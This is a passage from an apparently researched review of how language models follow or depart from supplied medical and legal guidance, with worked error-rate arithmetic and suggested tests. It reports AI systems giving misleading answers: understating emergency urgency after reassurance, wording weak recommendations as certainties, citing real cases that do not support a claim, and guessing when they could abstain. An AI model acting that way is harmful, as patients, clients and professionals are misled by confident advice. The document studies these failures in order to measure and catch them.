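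Having several copies of a model discuss a case was not a reliable substitute for rules either. On the multiple-choice questions, MedAgents, in which models play different specialists, scored 69.4% with Qwen, about the same as MedDEx, but needed 20.7 model calls per question compared with two for MedDEx. With Llama, it scored 56.1%, about ten points below the single model.

Choosing the right scenario affected the final treatment plan less than readers might expect from the table. When a model with the bare list replaced the software, the plan's agreement with the clinician's fell by 4.7 points, from 65.5 to 60.8 out of 100, perhaps because neighbouring scenarios share many treatments. Giving the model the guidance for all nine scenarios, instead of only the selected one, lowered agreement by 15.7 points.

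So leaving out irrelevant guidance mattered more than having software choose what was relevant. The letting firm, for example, could attach only its page on notice periods instead of the whole property handbook. The result also fits the view that other text in the prompt competes with the rule, although a small model may just have had trouble handling a longer document.

### Errors in the facts

Software that applies rules can't correct a fact the model has misread. A lung cancer's stage depends on the tumour, the lymph nodes and any distant spread. MedDEx, using Qwen2.5-7B to read English records, got these right 52%, 71% and 67% of the time respectively, and all three right for only 27% of patients. The software applies the staging rules the same way every time, so most of the errors presumably came from the model's reading of the records.

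Lu and colleagues then left the treatment rules unchanged and gradually made the inputs worse. The full system chose the clinician's scenario 67.0% of the time when it had to work out the stage itself. With a free-text summary of the patient and a stage predicted by the model, the figure fell to 24.7%. An organisation that installs perfect rules may therefore see little benefit if the model supplies them with poor inputs.

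The letting firm would face a simpler version of this problem. Software can add 90 days to 4 March without error, but the model has to identify 4 March as the date the tenant receives the letter and 1 March as the date the landlord writes on it. The form should ask for both dates, because a single field labelled "date of notice" would encourage the mistake the software was meant to prevent.

Showing the user the form is one way to catch such mistakes. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for legal arguments. A model translates a plain English statement into a formal rule, and software calculates which conclusions stand. The translation has no effect until the user has seen and approved it. The system is a demonstration and has no accuracy figures, but a landlord could easily check two dates in the same way.

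### Training a model on the rules

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, is another way to make a model follow rules. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025, revised 2026) tests it on scores that intensive care doctors use to measure how ill a patient is. One of these, the SOFA score, rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings. A program can apply the rules to real patient records and write out each step, so the researchers could produce thousands of correct worked examples without paying doctors to write them.

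A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 15,000 such examples, calculated the total SOFA score correctly 97.9% of the time. The comparison models were given the rules and one example in their prompts. The same Llama model without fine-tuning was correct 11.1% of the time, a version with 70 billion parameters 23.6%, and Qwen3.6-27B, a newer reasoning model, 44.1%.

The total is a demanding measure because an error in any organ's rating can make it wrong. Qwen rated the nervous system correctly 98.2% of the time but the lungs only 65.2%. The researchers also used automatic number extraction to score answers, which could penalise a model that used an unexpected format.

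Fine-tuning also taught the model exceptions, such as that doctors may adjust an organ's rating if a patient has a chronic disease that would distort it. After training on cases with such exceptions, the model again got 97.9% of the totals right, while the best prompted model got 40.7%. But the prompts did not state the exceptions as rules. The prompted models had to infer them from one example, while the fine-tuned model had thousands, so the comparison can't show how well a prompted model would follow a written exception.

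The result still bears on the view that models fail to carry out rules, because a small model applied the scoring rules almost perfectly after enough training. Its failure before training was therefore not due to its size. The rules may have been too unfamiliar for the model to learn from one explanation and one example. Larger commercial models may need less training, but the hospital data's privacy rules prevented Staniek and colleagues from testing them.

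Unlike attaching a document, fine-tuning turns guidance into stored knowledge, which becomes the model's new default. This is a disadvantage when the guidance changes. If the letting firm trained its adviser on the 90-day rule to remove a conflict with its stored knowledge, and later changed the period to 75 days, the adviser might keep answering 90 because the training had created a new conflict.

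It also can't supply facts that nobody has yet. When the researchers asked the models to predict a patient's SOFA score for the next 24 hours, the fine-tuned model was right only 20.3% of the time, slightly less often than Qwen. The fine-tuned model still applied the scoring rules almost perfectly, but to inaccurate forecasts of the patient's condition.

Training and retrieval can be combined. In Giuffrè's work on hepatitis C, guideline authors gave a fine-tuned model with retrieval an average of 9.45 out of 10, and independent clinicians gave it 8.7. The baseline score was 6.4. This suggests the combination works well on questions about one disease, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

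### Which predictions held

The view that stored knowledge competes with supplied guidance most accurately predicted the effect of supplying a document. In the neuroradiology cases, attaching the guideline raised scores by 50 to 57 points when it was not American and by 7 to 23 points when it was. This helped most where the model's default was wrong. But the view can explain only some departures, because the models usually followed the document once they had it. Stored knowledge is mainly a problem when the right passage is missing from the prompt or surrounded by other text.

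Failure to carry out rules best explains the results when the right text was present and the case had several conditions. Given identical facts, software chose the clinician's scenario 20 points more often than the best-prompted model, and nearly all of its advantage came from patients whose scenario depended on their mutation and treatment history. Reasoning helped only with the broad group, so the prediction about it did less well. All of this evidence comes from small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores on short programs with unfamiliar rules suggest that a stronger model would close some of the gap, although medical records don't state facts as exactly as those programs do.

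The heuristic view remains largely untested here, because none of these experiments changed a tempting cue while keeping the correct answer the same, as the car-wash experiments did. The harm done by worked examples in the lung cancer cases may be evidence for this view, but the researchers would need to show that the model's wrong choices followed the examples that looked most similar to the case.

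The results count somewhat against the idea that these departures were good judgement. The lung cancer test used real clinicians' plans as its standard, and those plans could include sensible exceptions to the guideline. If the models had departed from the rules for good reasons, they should have agreed with the clinicians more often than software that could not depart at all, but they agreed less often. The software still differed from the clinicians in a fifth of cases. The guideline may have been wrong for some of those patients, while other differences may reflect misread records or mistakes by the program that extracted the clinicians' choices by keyword.

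### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would test a strong current model on cases that vary in two ways. The guideline's answer would match the model's default in half the cases and differ in the rest. Researchers would find the default by asking each question without the guideline document. Within each half, some cases would need one rule and others would need three or five. Every case would state its facts plainly so that reading errors could not confuse the result.

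If stored knowledge is the main cause, errors should cluster in the cases that contradict the default, even when they need only one rule. If the model fails to carry out rules, errors should increase with the number of rules, whether or not the case contradicts the default. To test for heuristics, the researchers could add a cue that usually goes with the default but is irrelevant under the guideline, such as a patient who looks typical of a different treatment group. An error that appears only with the cue would be good evidence that the model is using a heuristic.

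The same cases and facts should then be given to software that applies the guideline's rules. Where the model and the software disagree, specialists should choose the better recommendation without knowing which system produced it. If they usually prefer the software's recommendation, the model's departures are errors. If they prefer the model's mainly in cases where the guideline serves its purpose badly, at least some of its departures reflect judgement.

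The experiment would need far more cases than most of the studies above. Researchers would need about 200 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The hepatitis B study had five cases in total, and the neuroradiology study had 30.

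## When departures make advice unsafe to rely on

A tool that does well on average can do badly on a particular kind of question, so its average score is little help to a user who asks that kind. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a test in which legal and general AI tools answered legal research questions at least as accurately as lawyers. But when a question required a survey of one statute across all 50 US states, the legal tools did worse than ordinary ChatGPT, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

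### How the mix of cases changes the average

An invented example illustrates how much an average can hide. Suppose the letting firm's adviser is right on 98% of usual cases and 60% of atypical ones, a gap similar to the one in the contract-masking test. If a tenth of landlords have atypical cases, its overall accuracy is:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.942

Out of 1,000 landlords, 18 of the 900 with typical cases get a wrong answer, as do 40 of the 100 with atypical cases. The atypical cases are a tenth of the total but account for 40 of the 58 errors, or about 69%.

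| Share of atypical cases | Overall accuracy | Share of errors that fall in atypical cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.2% | 29% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 69% |
| 40% | 82.8% | 93% |

The adviser is the same in every row. A firm that lets mostly unusual properties could buy it because another firm got 97%, and get 83% itself.

A short trial can miss the problem. If a tenth of cases are atypical, 20 questions chosen at random have a 12% chance of including none of them (0.9²⁰). Staff reviewing the answers who can check only 100 of the 1,000 would find about six errors by choosing at random, but up to 40 by choosing the atypical cases. They would have to recognise those cases first, and Arbel and Hoffman had little success predicting which disputes would be hard.

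Published accuracy figures also depend on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) reports that six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time. Half of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. The models recognised most emergencies, and they more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be monitored at home. A clinic that sees mainly minor complaints might therefore get less than 89% accuracy.

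The risk of relying on a model's advice depends on more than its accuracy. A model is more likely to depart from its guidance when the case is atypical, when the rule is local or has recently changed, or when the supplied material doesn't cover the question. Departures do more harm when errors in one direction have serious consequences, and when the reader can't see the departures.

### When the case is atypical

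OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested how urgently the tool advised people to seek care, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. The tool recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, so a tester who tried only those would have thought it was safe. Yet across all the emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time. For example, it advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to get an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

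Irrelevant reassurance also affected the advice. In borderline cases, when family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. If 5% of recommendations would have changed anyway, this would raise the figure to about 38%. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6 corresponds to a range of 16% to 66%. This looks like anchoring, which was not detected in the Polish disability assessments.

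Rare conditions cause a similar problem. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026), four models diagnosed a common lung disease much more accurately than a rare disease, but the study tested only one disease of each kind, which is too few to generalise from. Most tests would not reveal such a gap. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026) notes that current evaluations do not specifically include atypical presentations.

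### When the rule is local or has recently changed

Whether a legal answer is correct can depend on the state and the year. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a claim is reliable only if its authority supports it for the relevant place, date and court, so a genuine citation is not enough.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested this with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in US states. They took the correct answers from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Two commercial research tools, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, were right 58% and 64% of the time. STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped develop, was right 83% of the time.

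Some of STARA's errors came from provisions that had expired but remained in the legal code. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, it cited a formula based on 67% of a worker's after-tax weekly wage. That formula is in Michigan's code, but it applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The question was partly at fault because it didn't specify whether expired provisions counted. A letting firm risks the same mistake if it keeps its old notice rule in the same file as the new one.

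The answer key was also incomplete. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real provisions that the attorneys had missed, and correcting for these omissions raised its accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so those scores may be slightly too low. However, only five of the 47 apparent false positives they checked from Westlaw AI were correct. Westlaw AI also limited questions to 300 characters, which left little room to explain what each question meant.

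Business advice also depends on local rules, but the evidence on this is weaker. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 413 management problems set in particular European markets, such as a German personnel decision that has to involve a works council. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of them. The models did comparatively well on local customs and regulations and worst on reasoning, so local rules were probably not the main cause of the low score. The models also received no documents, so the study measures their stored knowledge and judgement, not how they treat guidance.

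Human experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 problems, but the comparison favours them because they had also written the questions and the marking checklists. They had revised each problem, about 30 times on average, until a model's answer met no more than 60% of the checklist.

### When the material is silent

A model should abstain when none of the documents it has been given settles the question. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models do this with legal authority, using 5,314 passages in which a US court cites an earlier case. Each passage omitted the earlier case's holding, which is what the court decided in that case, and the model had to choose the correct one from five candidates.

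Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 items, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" became the right answer. Demir compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", a new type that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
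|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Most of the models usually chose a holding even though the prompt let them decline. Jev chose a wrong one least often, but it also rejected the right holding in about a quarter of the items that had one. Demir suggests that ordinary models rarely abstain because their training and testing reward correct guesses but never admissions of uncertainty.

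These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest commercial models may do better. The test also covers only one kind of missing authority. A real search might instead return a case that a later court has overruled or one from the wrong state.

An adviser faces the same choice when a landlord asks whether she must use registered post and the firm's rule does not cover it. A model that always picks whatever is closest to an answer will give her a requirement the firm never set.

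### When errors in one direction cost more

A wrong citation can end up in a court filing, whereas a needless answer of "none" makes a lawyer spend time looking something up. Demir therefore tried a system that accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent every disagreement to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but needless reviews, where a person had to look although the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

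Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. If it is k times as bad, the total cost per 100 items is:

Gemini alone: 18.4k + 3.0

Gemini with pplx-decider: 9.4k + 12.7

The two are equal when k is about 1.08, so pairing is better if a wrong citation is even slightly worse. If it is five times as bad, pairing reduces the loss from 95.0 to 59.7. Demir knows of no study that has measured k for legal research. Staff would also have more work than the 12.7% suggests, because they would have to deal with the items correctly flagged as having no right holding.

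Two tools with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In a test by Afane and colleagues, Westlaw AI found 91% of the state laws that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were right, the same share as for a tool that always answered "yes". Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its "yes" answers, but found only 29% of the laws. Suppose a client has to repay an overpaid benefit unless state law allows a waiver. If the tool misses the waiver, she may pay money she doesn't owe, whereas her lawyer should discover a wrongly reported waiver on reading the statute.

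In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) asked four models 26 yes-or-no questions about dental treatment that keeps the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. Average accuracy was between 91% and 97%, but GPT-5 wrongly answered "yes" to 15.1% of the questions whose answer was "no", compared with 1.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A wrong "yes" could lead a dentist to preserve tissue in a tooth that needs root canal treatment, and a wrong "no" could lead to root canal treatment that the patient doesn't need.

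The prompt may also affect which way a model errs. When the researchers told Gemini it was an experienced endodontist, a specialist in the inside of the tooth, its rate of wrong "no" answers rose from 3.7% to 10.2%, though the change was not statistically significant.

The differences between models depend on very few questions. The percentages imply that 14 questions had the answer "no" and that the analysis counted nine answers to each. GPT-5's 15.1% is then 19 wrong answers out of 126, about as many as it would give by getting the same two questions wrong every time. The models received no guideline text, so the study tests whether they could recall the guideline, not whether they would follow it if given a copy.

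### When the reader can't see the departure

An answer can give the right recommendation and still mislead by sounding too certain. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on one short case for each of 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps. GPT-5's advice agreed with the recommendation in 54 cases (91.5%).

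Three specialists also judged whether the wording matched the strength of each recommendation and the quality of its evidence. A weak recommendation leaves room for a patient's circumstances and preferences, so telling the patient what she "must" do overstates it. The wording was appropriate for 86.4% of the strong recommendations but for only 5 of the 15 weak ones. Fourteen of the 15 answers about weak recommendations had the right content, so at least nine gave correct advice in misleading wording. A patient or a busy doctor could not detect this without checking the guideline.

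A better prompt mostly fixed the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5 to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the evidence, the wording was appropriate in 56 of 59 cases. Some improvement was likely, because the instruction described what the specialists were marking, and the specialists knew how strong each recommendation was. GPT-5 had no guideline text in this study, so it either failed to recall the qualification or failed to express it. An adviser that had read the guideline could still leave out the same qualification.

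Legal citations can mislead in a similar way. A reader can expose an invented case by searching for it, but a real case that does not support the claim will pass that check. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this problem with the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, a tool might report that the courts are split and cite a real case that does not support that claim. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. It covers only errors that somebody caught, and 933 of the matters included a real authority that did not support the point.

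Retrieval reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time.

False citations have not declined steadily in newer models either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. False citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These rates include only cases that did not exist or had the wrong name, so they leave out the errors that are hardest to see. The study did not test the models that have since replaced GPT-5.1.

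Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could find the errors. With access to legal databases, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the false citations in 1,300 excerpts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0%. These two figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. It found 83.2% of misstated holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Such a tool could help a lawyer decide which citations to check first, but the lawyer would still have to read the cases, including some the tool had not flagged.

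### Who answers for the advice

Medical and legal bodies mostly hold the professional responsible. The American Medical Association says it adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should assist with decisions but not make them autonomously. Under a framework it then published with the Digital Medicine Society, physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions that fit the patient, according to Medical Economics' *What physicians need to know about the AMA's new AI framework* (2026). The American College of Physicians similarly holds that independent clinical judgement should govern the use of AI, in a paper reported in Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

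Legal bodies are turning the same principle into specific duties. Demir describes a State Bar of California proposal to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed in August 2026, and the proposal was not yet in force. A proposed Texas rule would make anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Courts already expect lawyers to read every authority they cite, wherever it came from. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

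People who are responsible for what a model produces may still fail to check it. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has kept growing despite tougher penalties. Some lawyers told courts that they hadn't had time to check. People who represent themselves are in a worse position, because they often don't know that AI can invent cases and can't afford the databases they would need to check citations. A patient using ChatGPT Health at home may likewise make a decision without a professional checking the advice.

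### What a professional can check

A professional can't inspect a model's reasoning but can test its answers. The most useful check on an individual answer is to read the passage it relies on in the original document, rather than the model's quotation, which may be wrong or leave out an important condition. The professional should check that the passage supports the claim, states it as firmly as the answer does, and applies to the place and date in question. These checks would catch Michigan's expired formula, the Missouri case and the overstated colonoscopy advice.

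The reader should also look for exceptions on other pages, such as the letting firm's clause on fixed terms. Finding a passage that supports the advice does not prove that the model used it. Demir found that the strongest models could choose the right holding about three times in four from the case citation alone, compared with one time in five by guessing. They had evidently learned much of the case law in training.

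The altered-document test shows whether the answer depends on the rule. If a test copy of the rule says 75 days instead of 90 and the adviser still gives the landlord the same date, it would probably also miss a real change. The firm should test the exceptions separately, because an adviser can follow a new number and still ignore a new condition.

Asking the same question again in a fresh conversation can reveal an unstable answer, but a consistent answer is only weak evidence of accuracy. Afane and colleagues ran a similar test, asking Lexis+ AI the same 24 questions in a survey of every state and then for three states at a time. It changed 12 of its answers. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 both times, and seven of those answers were wrong.

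Suppose a user asks an adviser the same question three times. The question has two possible answers, and the adviser gives the wrong one in 40% of runs. All three answers will agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so the user will see a disagreement the other 72% of the time. If the adviser is wrong every time, the answers will always agree, and repeating the question won't reveal the error.

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first, as it did in Demir's test. But models often fail on the same questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found near-perfect average scores but identical errors on the hardest questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) lists a question on children's brain imaging that the models got wrong in all 34 configurations tested. Agreement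 between models is least reassuring on unusual cases, where a user is most likely to want a second opinion.

The last check is to remove the passage that contains the answer and see whether the adviser abstains. The firm should leave a similar rule in the test copy, such as one requiring 60 days' notice of a rent increase, because the adviser is more likely to answer wrongly when it finds a near match than when it finds nothing. If it tells the landlord 60 days, it has used the closest rule available. If it says 30 days, it has probably fallen back on its default. If it still says 90 days, the rule may appear elsewhere in the documents, or the adviser may have the figure from an earlier conversation.

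An adviser also has to answer when the passage it needs is available. Before further training, a small model in Demir's test chose a wrong holding in only 21.8% of the items that had no right one, the lowest rate in the table. But it also answered "none" in 58.1% of the items that did have a right holding, which means much of its apparent caution was indiscriminate.

The adviser's maintainers can run the tests with altered and missing passages before launch and repeat them whenever the rules or the model change. The tests need many trials. An adviser that fails one time in ten would still abstain correctly in all of 30 independent trials about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so the true failure rate could be almost 10% even after a perfect result.
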